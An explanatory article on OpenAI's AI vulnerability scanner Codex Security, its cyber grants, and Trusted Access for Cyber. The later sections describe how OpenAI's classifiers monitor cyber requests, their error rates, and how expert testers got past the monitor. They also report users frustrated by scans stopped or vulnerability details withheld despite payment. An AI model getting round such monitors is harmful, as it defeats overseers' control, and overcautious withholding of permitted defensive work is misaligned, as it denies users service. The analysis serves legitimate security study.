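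The agent is supposed to work out what a check should guarantee and then try to defeat it. It isolates the few lines that matter and writes what OpenAI calls "micro-fuzzers" for them. For harder cases, it can turn the conditions into logical formulas and give them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all. The agent therefore uses fuzzing on small pieces of code when the model predicts it will help. The launch statement is accurate only in the sense that the agent uses the model's reasoning, not a fuzzer, to choose where to look.

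OpenAI considered giving the agent a static analyzer's report as a starting point but decided against it. It worried that the report would draw the agent toward places the analyzer had already searched and pass on the analyzer's assumptions about which checks work. OpenAI also wanted to know which flaws the agent had found by itself. It still advises customers to keep using their static analyzers, which catch known patterns predictably.

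### The launch figures

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories. This figure measures recall, the share of real flaws that a detector finds. OpenAI did not say how many repositories there were, who chose them, how many flaws they contained or how serious those flaws were. The choice of flaws may also have raised the figure, because GPT-5 may have read about the known ones during training, and planted flaws can be easier to recognize than programmers' accidental mistakes.

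OpenAI also gave no result for any other tool, or for a human reviewer, on the same repositories. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether Aardvark's score is excellent or unremarkable, because a cheap static analyzer might have found 20% of the flaws or 90%. The most serious omission is the false-positive rate, since a program that raised an alarm on every commit would have perfect recall but be useless.

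The second figure was ten CVEs in open-source software. These are better evidence than the benchmark in one respect, because they show that Aardvark can find new flaws in real software, where nobody had planted them. OpenAI didn't say how many projects it had scanned, how many of its reports maintainers had rejected or how much work its own engineers had put in, so readers can't tell how often Aardvark finds such flaws. It also didn't give the severity of the ten, and a CVE can describe a minor flaw as well as a severe one.

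OpenAI's third figure, that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, describes programmers' work rather than Aardvark's performance. OpenAI attributed it to "our testing" but didn't say whose commits it tested or how it identified the faulty ones. If Aardvark was used to find the bugs, false alarms would raise the figure and missed bugs would lower it. "Bugs" is also a broader category than "vulnerabilities", since many bugs are of no use to an attacker.

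Because faulty commits are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the missing false-positive rate. At the 1.2% figure, a hypothetical project with 10,000 commits would have 120 faulty ones. If the agent finds 92% of those, it raises about 110 correct alarms. The table shows the results for different false-positive rates on the 9,880 clean commits, counting one alarm per commit.

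| Clean commits that set off an alarm (hypothetical) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 110 | 10 | 92% |
| 1% | 110 | 99 | 53% |
| 5% | 110 | 494 | 18% |

In the last case, someone has to read between five and six alarms to find each real flaw, even though the agent's recall is still 92%. This also counts every bug as a security flaw. If only a tenth of the faulty commits contained vulnerabilities, then at a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 10% of alarms would identify a vulnerability. An agent that tests suspected flaws in a sandbox might well do much better, but OpenAI's launch figures don't show whether it does.

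### The beta results of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and offered it to paying ChatGPT customers as a research preview, with the first month free. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous 30 days of the beta, the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is roughly one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114.

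OpenAI took the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the agent could identify serious problems while "minimizing noise to reviewers". But a low rate helps reviewers only if most of the findings are correct, and OpenAI didn't report how many of them the customers had confirmed. It also didn't say how many less serious findings there were, which take time to read too.

OpenAI eventually reported that the false positive rate "on detections" had fallen by more than half across all repositories, and that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. It also reported an 84% cut in noise in one repository, which it had selected. OpenAI did not give the starting level for any of these figures. If the first figure refers to the share of alarms that were wrong, halving it would take the worst case in the table from 82% to 41%, and the middle case from 47% to 24%. Either improvement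 would help reviewers, but they would still trust a product with 24% false alarms far more than one with 41%.

Early in OpenAI's own use, the agent found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests on their behalf, and a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers' accounts. OpenAI says its security team patched these and many other problems within hours.

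By March the agent's open-source work had led to fourteen CVEs, "with dual reporting on two", which presumably means someone else also reported those two flaws. OpenAI's list of examples contains sixteen identifiers, so the two may be in addition to the fourteen. Unlike the launch announcement, the list lets outsiders look up each flaw. Seven are in a single project, Thorium. The flaws on the list vary a lot in seriousness. One is a memory overflow in how OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, handles certain encrypted messages, and another is a division by zero that can knock out a service. Most of the agent's 11,000 serious findings were in customers' repositories, and flaws in a company's private code seldom receive CVE numbers, which may help explain why there were only four to six new CVEs in four months.

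### Free scanning for open-source projects

When it launched Aardvark, OpenAI said it planned to scan selected non-commercial open-source projects for free. By March this had become part of a wider program for open-source maintainers that also included ChatGPT accounts and code review. The maintainers of vLLM, software for running language models, were already using the agent to find and patch flaws.

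According to OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source*, core maintainers can apply for six months of ChatGPT Pro, but OpenAI decides on access to Codex Security case by case because of what its models can do. A maintainer could therefore receive the coding assistant but not the security scanner.

Many maintainers told OpenAI that they already had more vulnerability reports than they could handle, and that too many of those were bad. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which pays security researchers to check the findings and patches before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that more than 30 projects had signed up, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. The first sprint lasted five days and produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of merged patches.

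OpenAI later reported that its open-source work had covered 41 projects and produced 858 findings and 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. That is a little over half of the patches, or one accepted patch for every six findings. Some of the others may still have been awaiting review. The agent's contribution can't be separated from that of the researchers, who could also use other OpenAI models. Even so, the number of accepted patches is one of the more informative figures OpenAI has published, because the people who decided whether to accept them were outside the company and would have to maintain the patched code.

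### How OpenAI reports flaws to other companies

When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, it follows its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), introduced in June 2025. The September 2025 version requires a security engineer to review every finding from an automated system before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI then contacts the software's maker privately, with steps for reproducing the flaw where possible. It asks for credit as "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" and generally stays out of bug bounty programs, in which companies pay for such reports.

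Unusually, OpenAI sets no date for publishing the vulnerabilities it finds. Many security researchers give the software's maker a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish whether or not a patch is ready. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly. An overworked volunteer who receives twenty valid reports in a week can't fix them all by a fixed deadline.

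The argument for deadlines is that some software makers do nothing without one, while people unknowingly keep using the flawed software and anyone with a comparable model may find the same flaw. OpenAI can still publish a flaw without the maker's consent if attackers are already exploiting it, if the maker doesn't respond or take proper action, or if OpenAI decides that publication is in the public interest. It can also inform bodies such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI decides whether to do any of this, since the policy is not a contract and the company reserves the right to depart from it.

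Customers who use the product on their own code face a different disclosure problem. By the summer of 2026, Codex Security could comment on pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers discuss before merging them. Anyone who can see a pull request can see the comment, so a careless setting on a public project could reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone has fixed it.

### From thousands of fixes to half a million

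The totals OpenAI reported grew quickly after March. In April, according to Sébastien's blog post *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* (2026), OpenAI reported that the agent had helped fix more than 3,000 critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI said that by 22 June the cloud version had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. It also said that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that the system had automatically classified more than 500,000 as fixed.

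Much of the increase from 3,000 to 500,000 in about two months must come from a change in what OpenAI was counting. The June figure covers findings of every severity, or about one fixed finding per 60 commits. In March, the agent had reported only one critical or high-severity finding per 106 commits, fixed or not. Unless the rate of serious findings had risen sharply, many of the 500,000 were probably minor.

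OpenAI did not explain how the system decides that a finding is fixed. If it checks whether the flagged code is still there, it could count a finding as fixed when a programmer deleted the code for unrelated reasons, or when the finding was a false alarm and the code was later rewritten. The 70,000 findings that people marked by hand are more convincing, though OpenAI did not give the total number of findings.

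### The command-line tool and its first users

In late July 2026, OpenAI published the code for a command-line version of Codex Security under an open-source license. Teams can run it from a terminal or have it check each code change automatically, and can set it to block changes with serious findings. But only approved customers could use the scanner behind it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*. Sébastien noted that OpenAI had also published thirteen sets of instructions the model follows to find different kinds of flaw, so people without access could still read how the scanner searched.

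Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News found the tool and began trying it before OpenAI announced it. One of them scanned a small open-source library. After more than 40 minutes with no sign of progress, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the scan as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the user was told to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber. The scan used a quarter of the user's weekly allowance. Another user lost half a week's allowance when a scan failed after about 50 minutes because the repository had changed in the meantime. A third lost about $13 when the tool hit the account's limit on tokens per minute, retried for a minute and then stopped.

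Another complaint was that the model sometimes told users it had found a vulnerability but would not reveal what it was. Such details can help attackers as well as defenders, but one commenter thought OpenAI should refund the cost when the model withheld them, since the customer had paid for nothing.

An OpenAI developer who had helped build the tool answered many of the complaints. He agreed that a brief rate limit shouldn't end a scan, conceded that users could not resume a failed one, and apologized to people who had lost money. He could offer less on the refusals. He wrote that the command-line tool did not bypass the model's safeguards, and that Trusted Access might reduce refusals but was not "a blanket bypass". Sébastien reported that one maintainer had applied for access twice without getting an answer. Sébastien considered the refusals harder to fix than the crashes because they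 came from a policy decision.

These are anecdotes from people who were trying an unfinished tool, and satisfied users have less reason to post. But the anecdotes show how a failed scan affects the person running it, which OpenAI's totals leave out.

OpenAI soon dealt with some of the problems. Its post for developers describes a live progress display and deep scans that can resume after an interruption. Scans could still exceed their spending limits. Sébastien had read of a user who spent over $100 despite setting a limit, and documentation for a later version, on Socket's *@openai/codex-security* page, warns that requests already under way can still push the cost above the maximum. The same documentation explains how to run scans with other companies' models, which the developer had said in July was not yet officially possible. This weakens OpenAI's restrictions on the scanner, because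 its safeguards don't govern what another company's model will report.

In late 2026, a year after Aardvark's launch, Codex Security was still a research preview. OpenAI had begun charging for the cloud version by the amount of text the model processed. Existing customers had to agree before paid use began, and scanning would pause if their money ran out. The cloud version came with Daybreak Blue, the broader of OpenAI's two tiers of special access for defenders, but customers could not use that access in other products.

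### An independent test

In October 2026, Yang, Yang and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, which provides some of the information missing from OpenAI's launch figures. They collected 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox, V8 and OpenSSL. Seven of the changes were failed attempts to remove a vulnerability. The researchers gave each change to an AI agent along with the rest of the code, but no hint of the flaw. An agent got credit only if it explained the actual cause. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the reports, and a second model agreed with it on about 97% of them.

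The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice, once in OpenAI's ordinary Codex software and once with the Codex Security plugin.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | With Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of 265 | 148 (55.8%) | 126 (47.5%) |
| Changes with no findings at all | 41 | 72 |
| Average findings per change | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Estimated cost per scan | $0.74 | $3.74 |
| Minutes per scan | 2.7 | 7.3 |

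The plugin cost about five times as much and found fewer flaws. It caught nine that the model had missed without it, but missed 31 that the model had found. For 21 of those 31, it reported nothing. This looks like the result of designing the plugin to leave out doubtful findings, which is what OpenAI said maintainers wanted. The tradeoff might be worthwhile if most of the missing reports were wrong, but the researchers didn't measure that.

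Comparing 47.5% directly with OpenAI's 92% would be unfair. The flaws came from some of the most complicated software in wide use, and Yang and colleagues tested the plugin, not the full cloud product. They limited it to reading the change and the code around it, with no long builds or tests, so it had little opportunity to confirm suspected flaws by triggering them. They also switched off its ability to divide work among several agents. But the model was tested without the plugin on the same 265 changes, so the difficulty of the flaws can't explain why it did worse with the plugin.

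When the researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a comparable security tool from Anthropic, its recall rose from 73.8% to 81.5% on the changes that the tool completed. It also produced more than three times as many findings, and the typical cost was about ten times as high. Choosing a newer model made a bigger difference, since GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% of the flaws without any security tool.

Codex Security found 60.8% of memory-safety flaws, such as reading beyond the end of a list, but only 33.7% of logic errors. This fits poorly with OpenAI's account of what its agent does best, because logic errors are the category closest to the faulty checks that OpenAI says static analysis misses. GPT-5.6 Sol alone was also weaker on logic errors, finding 43.0% of them compared with 69.6% of memory-safety flaws. About a third of the logic errors were in V8, where every kind of flaw was hard to find, but the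 gap remained when the researchers left V8 out.

The researchers also had the plugin review the same changes with the later fix applied, and it still reported at least one problem in 54% of them. Some of those reports may describe other real flaws, so this test doesn't give a false-positive rate either.

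## Cybersecurity grants and API credits

A security scan of one code change costs only a few dollars, but costs rise quickly for a team that checks every change or has an agent search a large program for days. OpenAI has offered to cover such costs for some defenders since 2023, mostly by offering use of its own models. Its largest commitment rose from $1 million that year to $1 billion in September 2026.

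| Announced | Amount | Form | Intended for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 million | API credits, direct funding or equivalents | Practical defensive projects | None stated |
| December 2025 | No sum | "Cyber security grants" | Academia, industry, open source | None stated |
| February 2026 | $10 million | API credits | Teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities | None stated |
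| March 2026 | Unstated share of $12.5 million | Grants through the Linux Foundation | Open-source security | None stated |
| By August 2026 | $17 million | API credits and "direct support" | Open-source security and maintainers | None stated |
| By September 2026 | Up to $1 million | API credits, Daybreak access, technical help | US states and utilities affected by attacks on water systems | None stated |
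| September 2026 | $1 billion | Subsidized Daybreak access, with training and support | Essential services and others with few security resources | Six months (a target) |

### The 2023 grant program

OpenAI planned to award the original $1 million in increments of $10,000. It suggested projects such as sorting security incidents automatically, building decoys to trap attackers and moving old code into languages that prevent memory errors. It excluded offensive projects and expected grantees to share their results for the public benefit. The program was also supposed to develop ways to measure how good AI models are at cybersecurity.

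More than 600 people and groups had applied for grants by June 2024, when OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) described eight of the funded projects. Researchers at Boston University were trying to make language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code, a task for which OpenAI later used Aardvark. The company Coguard was using AI to catch badly configured software. Three projects aimed to protect AI systems themselves. David Wagner's lab at Berkeley, for example, worked on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. An MIT group studied how to automate red-teaming, which means imitating an attacker to test defenses, and tried AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges. The program excluded offensive projects, but some of the research was plainly dual use.

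By March 2025, OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The average grant would have been about $36,000 if those projects had used the whole $1 million, but OpenAI gave neither the individual amounts nor the total it had spent. It described what the grantees were working on and, in one case, mentioned published code, but gave no measurements of whether anyone's defenses had improved.

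In March 2025, OpenAI also introduced microgrants, paid only in API credits, to let researchers try out ideas quickly.

### The $10 million in credits

In its December 2025 post about the rising cyber capability of its models, OpenAI wrote that it planned to explore further grants to find "bold, creative defenses" that might not come through the usual channels. It gave no amount or date for these grants.

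Eight weeks later, on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through the existing grant program. It wanted teams with a "proven track record" of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That requirement favors established security companies over the unconventional applicants OpenAI had described in December. OpenAI also changed the program's purpose from mainly funding research and new tools to "large-scale deployment of our models", according to a copy of its announcement in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. Cash may still have been available to some applicants, since OpenAI's undated *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asks whether they want a full research grant or just API credits.

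OpenAI named the first four recipients on 16 April in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Socket and Semgrep sell tools that protect the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that programmers build into their own products. Calif and Trail of Bits employ specialists who look for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's April announcement did not add to the $10 million it had already committed. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that commitment in February. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, reported that OpenAI had committed $10 million "alongside" the April launch, which makes it sound like a new sum. But OpenAI's April post refers to the same grant program, repeats the eligibility requirement almost word for word and says "we've committed", with no mention of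 additional credits.

It is unclear how OpenAI divided the credits, because neither OpenAI nor the two recipients that wrote about their grants gave an amount. Gooding (2026) writes in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* that Socket uses OpenAI's models in its system for detecting malicious software packages, which caught one within six minutes of its publication. Semgrep (2026) reports that users agree 95% of the time with its AI-assisted decisions about which findings matter. Both companies published these figures within a day of OpenAI naming them as recipients, so the figures describe existing products and can't show what the credits added.

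Neither company lacks resources the way a volunteer maintainer does. Socket says on its website that it received a $60 million investment at a $1 billion valuation. A grant to Socket can still help volunteers, because the company scans the public registries from which programmers download open-source packages. But volunteers benefit only through Socket's product, and Socket decides how to use the credits.

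### Larger commitments later in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI and six other organizations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, together gave $12.5 million for open-source security. OpenAI's share is not public. Two of the Linux Foundation's security initiatives would manage the money and work directly with maintainers (Linux Foundation, 2026). Unlike API credits, these grants could pay for people's time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help sorting AI-generated reports.

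By August, OpenAI was advertising $17 million in "API credits and direct support" for open-source security. The total covers work with Trail of Bits and Calif, which were also among the first recipients of the $10 million, so the two sums may overlap. OpenAI does not say how much of the $17 million is cash, though some of the total presumably pays the engineers who check Patch the Planet's findings. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro accounts, API credits and, in some cases, Codex Security, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

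OpenAI has published more results for its open-source work than for any of its other grants. In November, it reported that maintainers had accepted 458 of 661 patches (69%) across 65 projects, up from 54% in August. Some of the increase may come from maintainers reviewing patches they had received earlier. The advertised commitment was still $17 million, or about $37,000 per accepted patch. The actual cost per patch is unknown because OpenAI hasn't said how much it has spent, and the commitment also covers other support for maintainers.

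OpenAI announced the $1 billion on 3 September, when it launched *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It said it would give priority to water and electricity providers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program would start in the United States and then expand to partner countries. The only beneficiary OpenAI named was the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies and would run a pilot to train some of them. OpenAI had already offered up to $1 million in credits and other help to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems. It reported that teams had used that help to check their code and fix flaws without interrupting water service, but did not say how many teams took part or how many flaws they fixed.

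It is less clear what the $1 billion consists of. In one place OpenAI described it as subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidized access alone. The announcement doesn't specify whether "subsidized" means free or discounted, or whether the total counts only the discount. *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, an AI-assisted article on the software news site The DropTimes, notes that the application asks whether people need access, funding or both, and that OpenAI has not published detailed criteria for independent projects. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model.

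OpenAI wanted defenders to use the whole amount within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces had access to Daybreak when OpenAI made the announcement. If they shared the credits equally, each would have to use $500,000 worth by March 2027. A large security company might manage that, but a small water utility would struggle to find enough code to scan and enough people to deal with the results. To meet the deadline, the program would have to reach many more organizations or give most of the credits to heavy users. In November, OpenAI's Daybreak page still advertised the offer but did not report how much defenders had used.

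### How credits differ from cash

A $10 million grant in credits probably costs OpenAI less than $10 million, because credits are valued at the price customers pay, which normally includes a profit above the cost of running the model. If running the model cost half the list price, a fully used grant would cost OpenAI $5 million. Unused credits would cost it almost nothing. OpenAI doesn't publish its costs, so the actual difference is unknown. It could be small when computing capacity is scarce, since a grantee's scan might then use capacity that OpenAI could have sold.

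The value of credits also varies by recipient. Credits are nearly as good as cash to a company that already buys OpenAI's models, because it can spend the money it saves on staff. A volunteer who would never have paid for the models gains only the use of them. The volunteer can't sell the credits, because OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) prohibit transferring them or exchanging them for cash. The terms also limit all grants to the approved project.

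Credits can replace some labor, because models can look for flaws and write tests and patches. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day, and estimated that the work would have taken at least several weeks by hand. But credits don't pay a maintainer to read a report, decide whether a patch is safe and release a new version. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck had moved and that defenders were "overwhelmed with the number of vulnerabilities found". Providing more credits without adding reviewers could make that problem worse.

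The same problem affects utilities. In April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledged that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't operate advanced cyber models themselves. The company planned to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries, so the September program included training and more than 35 products and services from partners. Credits also can't supply workers who understand the physical systems they are protecting, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) pointed out that many operators need more of them.

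### What $10 million in credits could buy

The price of GPT-5.3-Codex gives a rough idea of how much searching the February commitment could pay for. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists $1.75 per million tokens of input (text the model reads) and $14 per million tokens of output (text it writes). Cached input, which the model has recently read and OpenAI can process more cheaply, costs $0.175 per million tokens. Outside developers could not use the model freely through the API at first, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* lists the same prices for the older GPT-5.2-Codex.

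The US government's testers were still getting new results from GPT-5.3-Codex after more than 50 million tokens, so the table treats 50 million tokens as one deep search. OpenAI did not publish the testers' mix of input and output tokens, which greatly affects the cost. The first and third rows give the range between output and ordinary input prices, and the other two use hypothetical mixes.

| What the 50 million tokens consist of | Cost per search | Tokens for $10 million | Searches for $10 million |
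|---|---|---|---|
| All output | $700 | 714 billion | 14,000 |
| 80% new input, 20% output | $210 | 2.4 trillion | 48,000 |
| All new input | $87.50 | 5.7 trillion | 114,000 |
| 90% cached input, 8% new input, 2% output | $29 | 17.3 trillion | 346,000 |

The last row may be the most realistic if the 50 million includes repeated text, because a coding agent rereads much of its working history at each step. The table uses list prices and leaves out failed runs and the cost of the computers on which the agent tests its ideas. It also doesn't show how many searches it would take to find a serious flaw.

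Even at the lowest estimate, $10 million could pay for one deep search of each of 14,000 projects, or for repeated searches of the few hundred that matter most.

Checking the results could easily cost more than the searches, even before anyone fixes anything. Suppose each search produced one report, and an engineer paid $100 an hour took two hours to check it. If the credits paid for searches at $700 each, checking all the reports would cost about $2.9 million and take one person roughly 14 years of full-time work. At $29 a search, checking would cost $69 million, almost seven times the value of the credits.

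### Do credits mainly build custom for OpenAI?

One objection to credits is that they help OpenAI win customers. A team that receives credits will connect OpenAI's models to its other tools, write instructions suited to them and train its staff to use them. When the credits run out, paying OpenAI may be easier than redoing this work for a competitor's model. The effect could be larger for companies like Socket and Semgrep, which use AI models in products they sell, because their use of the models grows with their sales. OpenAI also pursues this business openly, inviting companies in *Become a Daybreak partner* to "build, co-sell, and deliver" security products with it.

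The objection is plausible, but the credits can still help defenders. A patch for a flaw in Python protects people whichever company's model found the flaw. Recipients can also switch providers, since even OpenAI's own command-line scanner can run on other companies' models. If OpenAI published how many recipients become paying customers, it would be easier to judge whether they stay because of the quality of the models or the trouble of leaving.

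OpenAI gave two main reasons for offering the credits. In February, it wrote that many companies would soon have models with strong cyber capabilities, including some that anyone could download, so its own models should strengthen defense "from the outset". In April, it added that smaller organizations without round-the-clock security teams should benefit too. Both are reasons to get AI models to defenders quickly, but neither is a reason to give credits rather than cash. With cash, a team could have bought the same tokens from OpenAI or paid a maintainer to work through the reports it already had.

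## Trusted Access for Cyber: who gets restricted capabilities and how

Credits don't help a security team much if the model refuses the team's requests because an attacker might have sent the same ones. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long made work harder for people acting in good faith. With Trusted Access for Cyber, it began to also rely on evidence from outside the request, such as the user's identity, organization and other account activity.

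The program grew out of an invite-only pilot in December 2025. The AI Track's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.2-Codex with Enhanced Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that the pilot gave vetted professionals and organizations more permissive capabilities for defensive work. On 5 February, when OpenAI could not rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex, it opened the program to individuals who verified their identity.

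### Three kinds of request

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI distinguishes sustained campaigns from one-off crimes such as phishing or simple ransomware. Sustained campaigns often need custom tools and attackers who adapt. OpenAI concluded that the risk of severe harm is best judged over a whole operation. But a model has to answer one request at a time, so OpenAI also needed categories for single requests.

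| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate security work that could still help an attacker | Answer fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research, large-scale scanning or the use of attack tools on hardened systems, without theft or destruction | Help as far as possible without giving the high-risk details |
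| Harmful action | Working malware, theft of passwords or data, destructive acts or chained exploits on other people's systems | Refuse, or steer toward something safer |

Whether a request is harmful can depend on who owns the target. Running a chain of exploits against a stranger's server is harmful, but running the same code against the user's own server may be acceptable. The model usually can't check who owns a server, so it has to rely on what the user tells it.

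OpenAI's account of how the model handles high-risk dual-use requests isn't entirely consistent. It says in one place that it trained the model to complete dual-use requests and hold back only on unauthorized destructive actions, but in another that the model gives partial answers to high-risk ones, as in the table. This makes it hard to tell how much help an ordinary user could get from the model even if no other safeguard intervened.

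### How OpenAI monitored and restricted users

Two automated systems monitored what users wrote, what the model answered and which tools it used. The first was a fast classifier that checked only whether the text was about cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such text. It passed only the text it flagged to a second, slower model, which reasoned about the content and assigned it to a category.

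OpenAI could send a flagged request to a weaker model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post about the command-line version of Codex, identifies that model as GPT-5.2. Flags also counted toward a record of the account's behavior, which human experts reviewed in some high-risk cases. Depending on the record, OpenAI could warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. According to the blog post, OpenAI could reroute all of a user's requests after repeated flags, until the user resolved the matter through Trusted Access or the restriction ended.

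Any logged-in user had GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capabilities by default, subject to this monitoring. People who frequently used the high-risk capabilities had to verify their identity to keep them. The program supported penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), red-teaming, exploit development and the study of malware. Teams that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invite-only tier. Even trusted users were not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization, and those who frequently asked for harmful actions could lose access. OpenAI also initially withheld full API access, which Fortune noted would have let people automate the model at scale.

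Under these rules, a new user could begin high-risk work at once, and OpenAI would check their identity only after a pattern had appeared. An attacker who needed just a few answers might never reach the identity check. This is less of a problem if OpenAI is right that severe harm takes a long campaign, because a long campaign gives the monitor many chances to detect it. But an attacker could spread the work over several accounts. OpenAI said the remaining risks included banned users returning under new identities and mistakes by the company that verifies identities.

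### How often the monitor was wrong

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples labeled by security experts. An earlier version of the monitor had misclassified some of them, and others were near the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's results, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | User prompts | Model responses |
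|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of risky items that the monitor flagged) | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Correct flags per 100 risky items | 78 | 89 |
| Wrong flags per 100 risky items | 132 | 280 |

About three in four of the responses the monitor flagged were acceptable, and it missed about one in nine risky responses. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

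The monitor's error rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower than these. Most requests from programmers are clearly harmless, so the monitor should wrongly flag a much smaller share of them. But risky requests are presumably also much rarer in ordinary use, which lowers the share of flags that are right, as in the example of Aardvark's alarms. Suppose one response in 1,000 is risky and the monitor catches 89% of those. If it also flags one in 1,000 of the harmless responses, about 47% of its flags will be right. If it flags one in 100, only about 8% will be. OpenAI's card gives neither the share of risky responses in real traffic nor the share of harmless ones that the monitor flags.

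OpenAI counted the monitor's limited precision among the remaining security risks, because reviewers who have to work through many false alarms may be slower to notice a real attacker.

Expert testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, got past the monitor, but OpenAI concluded that it could still launch. It argued that such methods were hard to find, that its other checks could still detect people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because account reviews usually start with a flag from the same monitor. If someone has a reliable way past it, using that method repeatedly may not make them more likely to be flagged. Their failed attempts while looking for a method might still expose them.

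### GPT-5.4-Cyber

On 9 April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a new cybersecurity product. Five days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse security work less often. The model could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. Malware analysts need this ability because they rarely have the source code of the malware they study.

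OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also added tiers to the program. Customers who passed the basic check got existing models with fewer blocks on dual-use work. Those willing to further prove they were defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI said it was expanding the program to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but did not say how many had already joined.

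News outlets described the release in nearly opposite ways. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) presented GPT-5.4-Cyber as a model OpenAI considered too unsafe to release publicly, a week after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI was expanding the basic program but limiting the new model to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers.

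OpenAI wrote that it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time. It also warned that it might limit access for customers whose requests it doesn't store (an arrangement called zero data retention), because it would be less able to see what they were doing. The same could apply to customers who reached the models through another company's platform.

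### What each level of access allowed in GPT-5.5

In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels: the default model, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber (C# Corner, *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*). GPT-5.5-Cyber was for specialized work such as red-teaming and penetration testing.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows how access changes the model's response, using a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. In the first example, a user asks for a working exploit to check whether a fix works. The default model either blocks the request or offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 builds a vulnerable practice server, writes the exploit and documents how to fix the flaw.

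The user then asks to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests safer checks on systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for the attack and confirms that it works on a test service. The request does not prove that the live server belongs to the user, so OpenAI has to rely on its earlier vetting and on the user staying within the approved work. OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that wider access will require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they are authorized.

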